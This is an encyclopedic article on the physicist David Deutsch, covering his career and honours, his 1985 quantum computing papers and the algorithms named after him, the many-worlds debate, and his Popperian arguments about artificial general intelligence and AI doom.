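# David Deutsch: quantum computation pioneer and critic of AI doom

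## Education, career at Oxford and honours

David Deutsch (born 18 May 1953) is a British theoretical physicist at the University of Oxford and a founder of quantum computation, the study of computers that work by the rules of quantum mechanics. His 1985 paper described the universal quantum computer. He has written two books for general readers, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) and *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He is a prominent critic of predictions that advanced AI will bring catastrophe.

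Deutsch uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a program with every cognitive ability characteristic of people, above all the ability to create new explanations. AI doom is the view that advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory.

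Universality connects Deutsch's physics to the dispute about AI. He holds that the human brain is a universal computer, and that people are also universal in the sense that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He told the physicist Sean Carroll, in the podcast episode *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, that AGIs will therefore be people. Some may think many times faster than humans, but in his view none will be able to understand anything that humans in principle cannot. If he is right, one common argument for AI doom fails, because it assumes a machine whose thoughts no human could ever follow.

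Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* his favourite book, according to The Spectator Australia's profile *David Deutsch* (2025). In the same profile, Deutsch said that large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, are not the way to AGI.

### Cambridge and Oxford

Deutsch was born in Haifa, Israel, and moved to Britain with his family at age three. He studied Natural Sciences at Clare College, Cambridge, and then took Part III of the Mathematical Tripos, the university's advanced course in mathematics and theoretical physics.

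He also came across the philosopher Karl Popper at Cambridge, more or less by accident, as he told the podcaster Joe Walker in *Against Bayesianism*. His college tutor, Charles Parkin, was a historian whose job was to look after him rather than teach him, and Deutsch never had anything to say to him. After reading Bertrand Russell's history of philosophy, Deutsch had written an essay for himself about the importance of doing induction correctly. (Induction is the supposed method of inferring general laws from repeated observations, as when we conclude that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen every day so far.) He sent Parkin the essay so that they would have something to talk about, and Parkin asked whether "that Popper chappy" hadn't proved induction wrong.

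When Deutsch went out to buy a Popper book, the only one he could find at first was the second volume of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, a work of political philosophy, but its approach attracted him and he kept looking. He reckons it took about four years and several more books after he began calling himself a Popperian before he understood Popper. He acquired the philosophy he later brought to AI before he worked on quantum computers, as an undergraduate who told Walker he had wanted to be a physicist and "do it right".

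For his doctorate, Deutsch moved to Wolfson College, Oxford, where Dennis Sciama and Philip Candelas supervised him. In *David Deutsch*, a 2000 interview with Filiz Peach, he credited Sciama, a cosmologist, with a rare ability to choose and nurture excellent students, including Stephen Hawking and Martin Rees.

The thesis, *Boundary effects in quantum field theory* (1978), was about quantum fields in curved space-time. Physics has two fundamental theories, quantum theory and Einstein's general relativity, and they conflict in ways that no present experiment can resolve. Work on quantum fields in curved space-time partly joins them by treating matter with quantum rules while leaving gravity as Einstein described it, a curvature of the background. Physicists hoped that understanding this halfway case well would give them a clue to a full quantum theory of gravity. Deutsch told Peach that they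 did come to understand it well, but it gave no clue. The work convinced him that quantum theory is the deeper of the two and, at least for the moment, the more promising to work on.

### Texas, Everett and the turn to computation

In his first year as a graduate student, Deutsch happened to sit opposite Bryce DeWitt at lunch in an Oxford pizza place. DeWitt, an American physicist on sabbatical in Oxford, was one of the few defenders of Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory. In this interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Deutsch already thought the idea worth examining, since it was pure physics and needed no assumptions about minds or brains. He asked DeWitt what he now calls a very silly question, something like: if there are many copies of me, which one am I? DeWitt explained why that was the wrong question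 and how to think about it instead. Deutsch told Carroll that by the end of the meal he was completely convinced.

He then went to work with DeWitt at the University of Texas at Austin, though the dates are vague. On *About Me*, the career page of his website, Deutsch writes that he spent "several years" there after his studies at Cambridge and Oxford. Michael Banks (2021) gives the same account in a short biography in *Quantum physicist David Deutsch bags Isaac Newton Medal and Prize*, written for the Institute of Physics' magazine. Yet Deutsch told Peach that he worked under DeWitt in Texas "as a student", and he described DeWitt to Walker as "my boss". He probably started in Texas before finishing his doctorate and stayed on after it.

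John Wheeler had a looser connection with Deutsch than DeWitt did. Deutsch told Peach that Wheeler and Sciama had influenced him personally, but he describes only DeWitt as someone he worked under. Wheeler brought Everett to Austin in the late 1970s, long after Everett had left physics research, and treated him like royalty, even getting the seminar room's no-smoking rule waived for him. DeWitt arranged for Deutsch to sit beside Everett at lunch. Deutsch found him completely up to date with the subject and never saw him again. Deutsch credits DeWitt, rather than this meeting, with his conversion to the many-worlds view. He thinks he would have reached the same view in time from reading DeWitt and Everett, and that the Oxford lunch only made it happen sooner.

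DeWitt and Deutsch also visited Popper at home, mainly to tell him that he had misunderstood quantum theory and that Everett had solved the problem he had missed. Deutsch told Walker that Popper listened closely, asked all the right questions and said he would have to change a chapter of a book then in print, but the book came out with his original view unchanged.

Deutsch has given two compatible accounts of how this led him to computers. In 2000 he told Peach that the formalism and interpretation of DeWitt's approach to quantum mechanics got him interested in quantum computers. Scientific American's *Quantum Physics Titans Win Breakthrough Prize* gives a later account, which starts in May 1981, when Richard Feynman proposed at a meeting near Boston that a computer using quantum principles could solve problems beyond any ordinary one. Deutsch was not there but heard about it. Later that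 year, while talking with Charles Bennett of IBM, he realised that the existing theory of computation wrongly assumed the classical physics of Newton and Einstein, although the real world is quantum. He decided to rewrite the theory on a quantum basis but did not think the result would be new. "I just expected it to be more rigorous," he said. This work led to the 1985 paper.

The Feynman episode matters because Deutsch is so often called the "founder" or "father" of quantum computing. He was not the first to suggest a quantum computer, but his claim to the title is that he worked out what such a machine is in general and what it can do.

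### An unpaid professorship

After Texas, Deutsch returned to Oxford and has lived there since. He was a founder member of the university's Centre for Quantum Computation, which opened in 1998 at the Clarendon Laboratory, part of the physics department. According to his career page, he has been an unpaid ("non-stipendiary") Visiting Professor of Physics since 1999, a title that usually goes to scholars whose main job is elsewhere. His Oxford staff page, *Prof David Deutsch FRS FInstP*, still lists him as Visiting Professor in Atomic and Laser Physics, and a World Science Festival biography for an event in May 2026 also describes the post as "non-stipendiary".

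His career page lists no salaried position after Texas and no post at all between his return and 1999, a period that includes the 1985 paper. Deutsch does not explain there how he supported himself. Large prizes could not have supported him for most of his working life, since he received the two biggest with publicly known sums only from 2019 on, when he was in his mid-sixties.

It helps that Deutsch is a theorist, since theoretical work needs little beyond time. He told Peach that he took no part in quantum computing experiments "except as a spectator". Discover's *The Best Computer in All Possible Worlds*, a profile of Deutsch at 42, describes how he would rather work in his study than travel.

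Deutsch discussed the value of freedom in research at length in the Conjecture Institute's podcast interview *David Deutsch. How to reverse academia's stagnation* (2025). He advises the institute, which offers researchers a place to work outside the universities. He talked about his own search for a career in physics, how bureaucracy stifles discovery, and how to restore freedom to research. The interview also covered whether quantum computing would get funding today, which is a fair question given his own history. In 1981 he planned to redo a settled theory more carefully, with no new result in prospect, and few grant committees would have been eager to fund that.

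### Honours

Deutsch's prizes are for physics and the theory of computation, and none of the citations mentions artificial intelligence. The prizes are good evidence of his standing in quantum theory, but they don't support or undermine his views on AGI or AI doom.

Deutsch received his first major award in 1998, when the Institute of Physics gave him its Paul Dirac Prize and Medal. The citation, which he reproduces on his career page, credits him with work "leading to the concept of a quantum computer" and mentions his contribution to understanding how to build one from quantum logic gates, its elementary operations. The British Computer Society made him a Distinguished Fellow in the same year. Quantum computers hardly existed then, and two years later Deutsch told Peach that the most powerful one probably had three or four qubits (the quantum units of information) and that useful ones were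 decades away. He won the International Award on Quantum Communication in 2002 and the Edge of Computation Science Prize in 2005, before the Royal Society recognised his work.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, elected Deutsch a Fellow in 2008. Its citation, the broadest he has received, credits him with the first quantum algorithms, the first scheme for correcting errors in a quantum computer, and progress on the field's philosophical implications through a version of many-worlds. It also credits him with explaining the subject to the public in *The Fabric of Reality*. No other honour comes closer to recognising his philosophy, though the citation covers only his philosophy of quantum theory.

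In 2017 Deutsch received the Dirac Medal of the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste, Italy, which he shared with Bennett and with Peter Shor of MIT. ICTP's *Dirac Medallists 2017* credits them with using quantum mechanics to solve basic problems in both computation and communication. The medal is separate from the British Dirac prize he received in 1998, which was specifically for his work on quantum computers. Deutsch has an academic link to Paul Dirac, whom both awards commemorate, because Dirac supervised Sciama's doctorate.

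Deutsch was one of four winners of the 2018 Micius Quantum Prize for theory, with Shor, Juan Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller, and each received one million yuan. In his citation, the foundation that awards the prize singled out the quantum Turing machine, his quantum version of the abstract computer that Alan Turing defined in 1936. The foundation is based in Hefei, China, and Chinese entrepreneurs endowed it with 100 million yuan. The Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that it named its 2018 and 2019 winners together in 2019 because the first selection took longer than planned.

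The Institute of Physics honoured him again in 2021 with the £1,000 Isaac Newton Medal and Prize, its only award open to physicists anywhere in the world. The citation credits Deutsch with "founding the discipline named quantum computation" and with establishing the qubit as its fundamental idea. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Deutsch recognised by IOP*, he said that quantum computation changes none of the principles of quantum mechanics. He added that the discovery that a new kind of information had always been hidden in those principles matters more than any technology it may lead to.

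His richest award was the 2023 Breakthrough Prize in Fundamental Physics, which he shares with Bennett, Shor and Gilles Brassard of the Université de Montréal. It is worth $3 million, or $750,000 each if they divided it evenly. The Breakthrough Prize announcement (2022) lists each man's contribution. Bennett and Brassard devised a way of sending secret messages that even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power cannot break. Deutsch defined the universal quantum computer, proved that it could simulate any system obeying quantum mechanics to any desired accuracy, showed that a network of a few kinds of gate could do the same, and designed the first quantum algorithm to outperform the best classical one for the same task. Shor found the first clearly useful quantum algorithm, a fast method for factoring large numbers. The foundation also awarded a prize that year to Demis Hassabis and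 John Jumper of DeepMind for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Deutsch told the American Physical Society (APS) that he was glad to see quantum information "officially regarded as fundamental physics" after years of being filed under philosophy, mathematics, computer science or engineering.

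## The quantum computing papers and what they prove

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine is universal, meaning it can simulate all the others. Turing and Alonzo Church conjectured that this universal machine can compute anything we would naturally call computable. Mathematicians usually take this as a claim about a concept, namely that every attempt to define an algorithm precisely turns out equivalent to Turing's.

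In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), Deutsch treated the Church-Turing thesis as a claim about physics. He pointed out that we can add numbers only because the laws of physics happen to permit objects whose motion mirrors addition. Logic alone doesn't rule out different laws under which we could define addition but never carry it out, or a physical device that computes a function no Turing machine can.

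He therefore restated the conjecture as the Church–Turing principle, which holds that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". Such systems include any object someone could experiment on. A simulation is perfect if it gives exactly the same statistics as the original whenever the two are prepared in matching ways and matching quantities are measured. A machine operates by finite means if it works in steps, only a finite part of it moves in each step, that motion depends only on a finite part, and someone could write down the rule for the motion in full.

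In a world of classical physics, Turing's machine fails this test. A ball on a table has a continuum of possible positions, like the points on a line. The inputs to a Turing machine are finite strings of symbols, which can be numbered one by one. No numbered list covers a continuum, so most of the ball's states have no matching input. Programmers can round a position to as many decimal places as they need, but that falls short of the perfect simulation Deutsch required. He already wanted a quantum model of computation because classical physics is false, and this failure gave him another reason.

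No single observation could refute the principle, because nobody can try infinitely many programs to show that none of them simulates a given object. Deutsch compared it to the conservation of energy, which physicists also test indirectly. A theory that contradicts either principle and passes its own tests would refute that principle.

### The universal quantum computer

Others had already combined quantum theory and computation. Paul Benioff, an American physicist, had designed a computer that ran on quantum dynamics, but it showed no characteristically quantum behaviour at the end of any step, so a Turing machine could simulate it perfectly. Richard Feynman's "universal quantum simulator" was a lattice of tiny magnets whose interactions the user could choose freely. Deutsch thought it came closer but did not count it as a computer, because the user programmed it by changing its laws of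 motion. By his definition, a computer's laws stay fixed and the user changes only its starting state.

Stephen Wolfram independently reached a similar principle. In February 1985 he wrote in *Physical Review Letters* that universal computers are as powerful as any physical system can be, if a region of space holds only finite information and transmits it at a finite rate. Deutsch's paper came out that July, though the Royal Society had received it a year earlier.

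Deutsch kept Turing's layout of a finite processor and an unlimited memory, but built both from qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit has an amplitude for each value. The chance of reading a value is the square of its amplitude's size. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so two routes to the same result can cancel out. Physicists call this interference, and every quantum algorithm relies on it.

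In each step of Deutsch's quantum computer, one fixed rule acts on the processor and a single memory qubit, and the tape moves by at most one place. Observing the machine mid-run would disturb it, so Deutsch set aside one processor qubit as a flag that changes to 1 when the program ends. He then showed that Turing's operations, plus eight simple operations on single qubits, can approximate as closely as we like any transformation of a finite set of qubits that quantum theory allows.

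Deutsch used thermodynamics to get from arbitrarily close simulation to perfect simulation. Nobody can isolate a real object completely, so its behaviour always contains some noise from its surroundings. He proved that his machine can reproduce this noisy behaviour exactly by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, among transformations it can compute. It can therefore perfectly simulate any real quantum system with a finite-dimensional state space, which roughly means one with a finite number of distinguishable states.

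The theorem shows that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. Deutsch wrote that the question of whether nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe's states and dynamics better. He had some evidence that it does, because if the thermodynamics of black holes is right, any region with a finite surface area has only finitely many distinguishable states. In his 2012 essay on AGI, which the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes, he wrote that universality "remained a guess until the 1980s, when I proved it", but the 1985 paper supports a weaker claim.

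Deutsch's machine computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as Turing's. It can also generate true random numbers, reproduce the correlations between entangled particles, and do certain tasks faster.

### One query instead of two

Deutsch's example of a task that a quantum computer can do faster uses a function f that takes one bit and returns one bit. The task is to find out whether f(0) equals f(1). An ordinary computer has to evaluate f twice, once for each input.

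In the 1985 version, the machine puts the first qubit into an equal combination of 0 and 1 and evaluates f once, writing the answer on a blank second qubit. The pair now has amplitude 1/√2 for "0 with f(0)" and 1/√2 for "1 with f(1)". Reading the qubits directly would reveal just one of the two values. Deutsch instead chose a measurement with four outcomes, each of which adds up the amplitudes for 00, 01, 10 and 11 with its own pattern of signs and then halves the total:

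| Outcome | Signs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Probability if f(0) = f(1) | Probability if f(0) ≠ f(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "zero" (the values are equal) | + − + − | 1/2 | 0 |
| "one" (the values differ) | + − − + | 0 | 1/2 |
| "fail" | + + + + | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "error" | + + − − | 0 | 0 |

Suppose f is 0 for both inputs. The amplitudes are then 1/√2 for 00 and 10, and 0 for 01 and 11. The "zero" pattern gives half of 1/√2 + 1/√2, which is 1/√2, so this outcome has probability 1/2. In the "one" pattern the two terms cancel, so that outcome never occurs. The machine therefore never gives a wrong answer, but half the time it gives no answer and has to start again.

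Deutsch's quantum method needs two runs on average, no better than the ordinary method. He proved that no other way of decoding the quantum state it produces could improve the average, and concluded that quantum programs would never compute a function faster on average than ordinary ones. For three evaluations, his best method succeeded only one time in five. He thought quantum programs would have an advantage in tasks with a deadline, where getting an answer the same day half the time is worth more than always getting it a day late.

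That conclusion was too pessimistic. The algorithm that textbooks now call Deutsch's is a later one, as the physicist Dave Bacon noted in his blog post *Mythical man 26 years* (2011). The later algorithm works every time. Cleve, Ekert, Macchiavello and colleagues present it in *Quantum Algorithms Revisited* as an improvement on the 1985 version, which they say was "inconclusive" half the time. The improvement dates from 1996, according to *From quantum-codemaking to quantum code-breaking*.

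The trick is to prepare the second qubit, which Deutsch had left blank, with amplitudes 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. Evaluating f flips this qubit whenever f is 1. The flip swaps its two amplitudes, which is the same as multiplying the state by −1. The answer therefore appears in the signs of the first qubit's amplitudes, which are now 1/√2 for each input where f is 0 and −1/√2 for each input where f is 1.

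One more operation, the Hadamard gate, gives the first qubit a new amplitude for 0 (the sum of the two old amplitudes, divided by √2) and a new amplitude for 1 (their difference, divided by √2):

| f(0) | f(1) | Final amplitude for 0 | Final amplitude for 1 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | always 0: equal |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | always 0: equal |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | always 1: different |
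| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | always 1: different |

One evaluation settles the question with certainty. It does not reveal f(0) or f(1), only whether they agree.

### The Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm

In 1992 Deutsch and the mathematician Richard Jozsa extended the problem to longer inputs. The function f is known to be either constant, giving the same answer for every input, or balanced, giving 0 for exactly half of the inputs and 1 for the other half. The task is to find out which.

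Ten-bit inputs have 1,024 possible values. An ordinary computer that checks them one at a time might get the same answer 512 times in a row even though f is balanced, so it needs up to 513 queries to be certain. The 1992 algorithm needed two, and the modern version needs one. The modern version spreads the amplitude equally over all 1,024 inputs, turns each answer into a sign as before, and recombines the amplitudes. The final amplitude for measuring ten zeros is the sum of the signs divided by 1,024. If f is constant, the amplitude is 1 or −1, so the result is always ten zeros. If f is balanced, the 512 plus signs cancel the 512 minus signs, so the result is never ten zeros.

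This huge gap exists only if the answer must be certain. Otherwise, an ordinary computer could pick inputs at random and declare f constant if all the answers agree. For a balanced function, the chance that eleven random inputs all give the same answer is below one in a thousand, however long the inputs are. The algorithm therefore proved that quantum computers can beat ordinary ones at an exact task, by a margin that grows with the length of the input, but it gave nobody a practical reason to build one. In 1994, Shor's factoring algorithm provided that reason.

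### Does a quantum computer need many worlds?

Deutsch thinks we can also learn what reality is like from quantum computers. In the 1985 paper he imagined choosing tomorrow's best investment using two forecasts, each of which takes a program a day to compute. An ordinary computer would need two days, too late to make the investment. A quantum computer running his algorithm would fail on half of all days, but on the others it would do two days' computation in one. He argued that the many-worlds interpretation explains this simply, because the computer shares the work with copies of itself in other universes. He challenged supporters of other interpretations to answer the question "Where was it computed?"

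Deutsch used Shor's algorithm to make the challenge harder in *The Fabric of Reality*. Factoring a large enough number with it would use about 10^500 times the computing resources we can see, while the visible universe has only about 10^80 atoms. If the visible universe were all there is, he asked, where would the factoring take place? In Edge's *It's a Much Bigger Thing Than It Looks*, he told an interviewer that a quantum computer is "a much bigger object than the whole of the classical universe".

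Andrew Steane, who worked at the Oxford centre Deutsch had helped to found, replied in *A quantum computer only needs one universe*. He argued that quantum computers give no special support to many worlds, and that picturing vast numbers of simultaneous computations misleads people about how the machines work. In his view, a quantum computer carries out a small process that makes clever use of entanglement, the correlations between its parts, rather than an enormous process that is mostly thrown away.

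If the machine really holds 1,024 answers, it is odd that a user can only ever get one of them, and this favours Steane. Deutsch had acknowledged this limit in 1985. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), warns that taking parallel universes too literally leads to false conclusions, for example that a thousand qubits can store 2^1000 ordinary bits. He also asks why, even if Shor's algorithm does reveal vast resources in nature, we should call them parallel universes when we could equally say that there is one universe and it is quantum-mechanical.

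Counting the worlds is also difficult. The same qubit can be described as a combination of two states or as a single state, depending on the measurement we use, so if each state is literally a world, the qubit exists in either two worlds or one. *The Philosophy of Quantum Computing* (2021) raises this objection.

Some defenders of the many-worlds interpretation in quantum computing claim less than Deutsch does. *An introduction to many worlds in quantum computation* (2008) answers Steane point by point and recommends many-worlds as a good way to understand quantum computers, but explicitly declines to follow Deutsch in treating them as proof of it.

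The tables above use only amplitudes and signs, which physicists calculate the same way whichever interpretation of quantum mechanics they hold, so a working quantum computer cannot by itself show which interpretation is right. Deutsch would answer that a correct calculation is not an explanation. He wrote in 1985 that one could always translate his account into conventional terms, but only by losing what it explained. Readers who share his view that science should explain will find the argument much stronger than those who don't.

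### An artificial mind as a test

In another 1985 paper, *Quantum theory as a universal physical theory*, Deutsch also proposed an experiment that he thought could settle the matter. The experiment adapts a puzzle by the physicist Eugene Wigner, who imagined a friend making a quantum measurement inside a sealed laboratory. On the many-worlds view, the friend splits into copies that see different results. On the rival view Deutsch had in mind, a version of the Copenhagen interpretation, the measurement collapses the quantum state to a single result.

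*A physics lab inside your head* (Violaris, 2023) reduces the experiment to three qubits: the one being measured, the observer's memory, and a record. The measured qubit starts in an equal combination of 0 and 1. The observer looks at it and sends out a record that she saw a definite value, without revealing which. Someone outside then reverses the measurement exactly, erasing her memory of the value, and tests the qubit. If her observation caused a collapse, the test gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it did not, the qubit has returned to its original combination and the test gives 0 every time.

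The experiment works because the note proves that someone made an observation but contains no trace of the result, so it doesn't spoil the reversal. After the experiment, the observer would remember having seen one definite value, even though the final result required both. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* (Ćirković, 2001) quotes Deutsch's conclusion that the observer "must infer that there was more than one copy of himself".

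Nobody could reverse every change in a human brain, but the operator of a quantum computer can run a program's steps backwards. Deutsch brought AI into his work for this reason, writing in the Church–Turing paper that the test would have to wait for quantum computers and for "true artificial intelligence programs". So in 1985 he already assumed that a program could be a full observer, with experiences to report.

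Even a successful test might not show that the many-worlds interpretation is correct. Brukner (2015), in *On the quantum measurement problem*, expects the result that Deutsch predicted but argues that a Copenhagen physicist can accept it, provided that facts exist only relative to an observer. He doubts that many people hold the version of Copenhagen that Deutsch set out to refute. Eric Cavalcanti (2020), in *The view from a Wigner bubble*, agrees that the result would rule out a physical collapse at the moment of observation, but notes that other interpretations besides many-worlds also have no such collapse.

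Physicists have begun working towards such experiments. Bong and colleagues (2019) derived a related test in *A strong no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox* and suggested using an AI on a large quantum computer as the friend. In November 2026 Laux and Cavalcanti reported running very simple stand-ins for the friend on an IBM quantum processor, in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*. One flipped a switch according to what it had measured, another guessed a later result, and a third chose how much to bet on a later result. In every case the correlations broke a limit that must hold if each observation is a single absolute fact and no choice can influence events outside its own future.

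The result counts against those assumptions only if such programs qualify as observers, and they are far from being minds. The betting program, for instance, followed a policy that the experimenters had worked out in advance. Laux and Cavalcanti think a decisive test with a human-level AI may be far off, and that quantum hardware now lags well behind AI.

### From universal computers to artificial minds

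Deutsch has since tried to go beyond computation with constructor theory, which he developed with the physicist Chiara Marletto. The theory would express the basic laws of physics as statements about which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, such as a catalyst or, for transformations of information, a computer. Constructor theory is still a research programme and has no result as settled as the 1985 theorem.

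The older principle matters more for AI. If it holds in nature, some program would make a universal computer respond exactly as a brain does, because a brain is a finite physical object. Deutsch adds that such a program would think, because thinking is something the brain's physical processes do. His argument that AGI is possible therefore doesn't depend on how well current AI performs.

Some critics of the argument reject its principle. Roger Penrose, who communicated the 1985 paper to the Royal Society, argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding depends on physics that no computer can simulate. The philosopher John Searle instead denied that a simulated mind is a mind, remarking that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. The usual answer to Searle is that a simulated calculation still gets the right answer, and thinking may be more like calculating than like a storm.

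Simulating a brain may not require a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can approximate any finite quantum system as closely as we like, though the time and memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the system. Deutsch's definition of perfect simulation sets no limit on time or memory, so the program might take longer than the age of the universe to produce one thought. A proof that the program exists also doesn't tell us how to write it. Nor does it show that the result would be safe, since a computer that can simulate any brain can simulate a murderer's.

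## The two books and the 2012 essay on artificial general intelligence

Deutsch looked to Popper's theory of knowledge for a clue to how a thinking program might work. In the 1990s he left full-time academic employment for consultancy, writing and occasional lectures, according to a profile accompanying Michael Berry's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). His first book came out in 1997.

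### Four theories in one book

*The Fabric of Reality* combines four theories, which Deutsch calls strands: the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, Popper's theory of knowledge, Turing's theory of computation, and Darwin's theory of evolution as the biologist Richard Dawkins updated it. In *A new fabric of reality?* (1998), an article about the book, Deutsch complained that many experts use such theories without accepting that they describe the world. He compared these experts to the Inquisition, which let Galileo use a moving earth to predict what we see from the ground but forbade him to claim that it really moved. For Deutsch, thinking that science exists to make successful predictions is like thinking that aeroplanes exist to pass airworthiness tests.

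Popper's theory gives Deutsch his reason to believe in many worlds, since explaining interference takes more than predicting it. Quantum theory determines what computers can do. The theory of computation helps explain why we can understand the world, because one physical object, such as a brain, can contain a working model of any other. Knowledge also grows by trial and error in evolution, where selection fits genes to their surroundings much as criticism fits guesses to the facts.

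The many-worlds interpretation also gives life and thought a special place in physics. Parallel universes normally become less alike over time, and in his summary of *The Fabric of Reality* Deutsch names evolution and human thought as the only known processes that make them more alike. For example, a useful gene will be the same in many universes because organisms with a damaged copy tend to die out, while DNA that does nothing can differ from one universe to the next.

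This is how Deutsch, a physicist of computation, came to write about minds. He told Peach that scientists would have to abandon their 400-year-old consensus that humans are insignificant in the universe. He argued that if people colonise the galaxy, they will change its physical make-up, so nobody could predict its future without knowing what people will learn.

George Johnson, who reviewed the book for The New York Times, had "only the mushiest sense" of how the strands fit together. They can be separated, because someone who rejects many worlds loses the comparison between universes but can keep the other three strands, and Deutsch's argument about AI needs only those.

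### Conjecture and criticism

Popper held that people learn by guessing at an explanation, looking for what is wrong with it, and keeping it only while it does better than its rivals. Nothing proves the guess or makes it probable. Deutsch told Walker that science admits any conjecture and drops it when criticism succeeds.

He gave an example from Jules Verne's novel *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, which dates from about 1870, when nobody knew whether the South Pole lay on land or on frozen sea. Verne points out that there are far more icebergs near the South Pole than near the North Pole. Icebergs come from glaciers, and glaciers form only on land. If the far south were frozen sea, like the Arctic, its icebergs would have no source, so there must be a continent. Verne does not reason that explorers have found continents everywhere else and should expect another. He explains icebergs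 by something quite unlike an iceberg, and a critic could attack him by finding icebergs that form at sea or by showing that the south has fewer. (Deutsch admitted that he had never looked up the numbers.)

Deutsch thinks induction would have misled him about the calendar. He had seen years that began with 19 on thousands of consecutive days, but he was not surprised when one began with 20, because he knew how calendars work. Readers of the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* objected that he was attacking a very naive kind of induction. They said a program given every year from 1900 to 1999 could detect how the digits roll over and predict 2000, and that people learn from far richer data. Another reader answered that extra data helps only as long as the process that generates it stays the same.

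Deutsch's main opponents here are Bayesians, who hold that learning means updating the probabilities of theories in light of evidence. He accepts Bayes' theorem, the formula for this updating, but denies that theories have probabilities. He also relies on a proof that Popper and David Miller published in the 1980s.

A hidden die illustrates the proof. The theory is that the die shows six, and the evidence is that the number is even. The evidence raises the theory's probability from 1/6 to 1/3. Popper and Miller split the theory into the evidence itself and the claim "if the number is even, it is six", which they take to be everything the theory adds. That claim is true if the die shows 1, 3, 5 or 6, so it starts with a probability of 2/3. The evidence lowers that probability to 1/3. On this analysis, the evidence supports only the part of the theory that it establishes and counts against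 the rest.

The arithmetic is right, but a Bayesian can reject the split. The theory as a whole did become twice as probable, which is what matters to anyone betting on a six. The physicist Howard Barnum, in his 2012 Physics Today review of Deutsch's second book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, calls it "deeply problematic" to deny that evidence can raise the probability of a scientific law.

For AI, it matters more where the guesses come from. Any set of facts has a vast number of possible explanations, and Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) objects that Popper doesn't tell us which ones to adopt in the first place. A programmer has to write down a method for coming up with good ideas, even though scientists can have them without knowing how, and Deutsch agrees that nobody yet knows how to do this.

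### Good explanations

*The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) adds a test for explanations. A good one is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. The myth fails the test because a different goddess with a different grief would explain winter just as well. If the Greeks had learned that Australia has summer during their winter, they could have added that Demeter sends the warmth to the other side of the world.

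Astronomers explain the seasons by the tilt of the earth's axis, which leans each hemisphere towards the sun for half the year. Nobody can change the details of this theory without getting the seasons wrong, and it implies, with no adjustment, that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons. The theory also has what Deutsch calls reach. The blogger sirupsen's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* quotes him as noting that its original purpose was to explain the changing height of the sun in the sky.

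Walker asked by what standard an explanation is hard to vary. Deutsch answered that critics have refuted the known rivals along with their underlying assumptions. Claiming that the earth is flat and looks round because light bends would spoil many other explanations without replacing them. The LessWrong post *The worldview of David Deutsch* calls the test a rather subjective form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories. It says that Bayesians can at least measure simplicity by the length of a computer program, but that neither approach explains why simpler theories should be true.

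### Universal explainers and artificial creativity

Deutsch calls people universal explainers because he thinks they can in principle understand anything. He told the economist Tyler Cowen (2021) that believing in a limit to understanding is logically equivalent to believing in the supernatural, because whatever lay beyond the limit might as well be the work of Zeus.

Deutsch sees a sharp divide between people and other animals. The researcher Richard Byrne watched wild gorillas that had learned a series of hand movements for opening a difficult nut. Some had lost the use of a thumb, which made one of the movements pointless, but they still made it every time. Deutsch concludes that gorillas copy the movements without knowing what each is for, whereas a person who keeps doing something useless will have a reason, even a stupid one. He guesses that human creativity began as a better way of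 copying. In his account, once customs became too complicated to imitate, people had to work out their purpose. The same ability let them invent new explanations, though they hardly used it that way for tens of thousands of years.

Cowen expected a continuum between animals and people, and said that dogs understand human social life pretty well. He added that he would never understand the distribution of prime numbers. Deutsch replied that nobody understands anything fully. He claims only that people can always understand more.

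The chapter on artificial creativity applies these ideas to machines. In Turing's test, a program passes if a judge can't distinguish its typed conversation from a person's. Deutsch objects that the conversation alone doesn't show who created the answers, since the program may be repeating lines its programmer wrote. Barnum found this scepticism "nicely argued".

Deutsch has the same doubt about evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to candidate programs and keep the ones that work best. If a robot learns to walk this way, much of the knowledge may have come from the programmer. He proposes replacing the programmer's contribution with random numbers to see whether the robot still learns. If it does, he will concede that artificial intelligence is easier than he thinks. Naval's *If You Can't Program It, You Haven't Understood It* takes its title from a rule of Deutsch's. By that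 rule, nobody understands evolution either, because no evolutionary algorithm has matched what evolution does in nature.

### Optimism

Deutsch argues in the book that people can achieve anything the laws of physics permit once they know how. If some permitted change stayed out of reach however much people knew, that would be a regularity of nature, and therefore a law of physics, so physics would not permit the change after all. He told John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that "all evils are due to lack of knowledge" and that only the laws of physics limit what people can learn.

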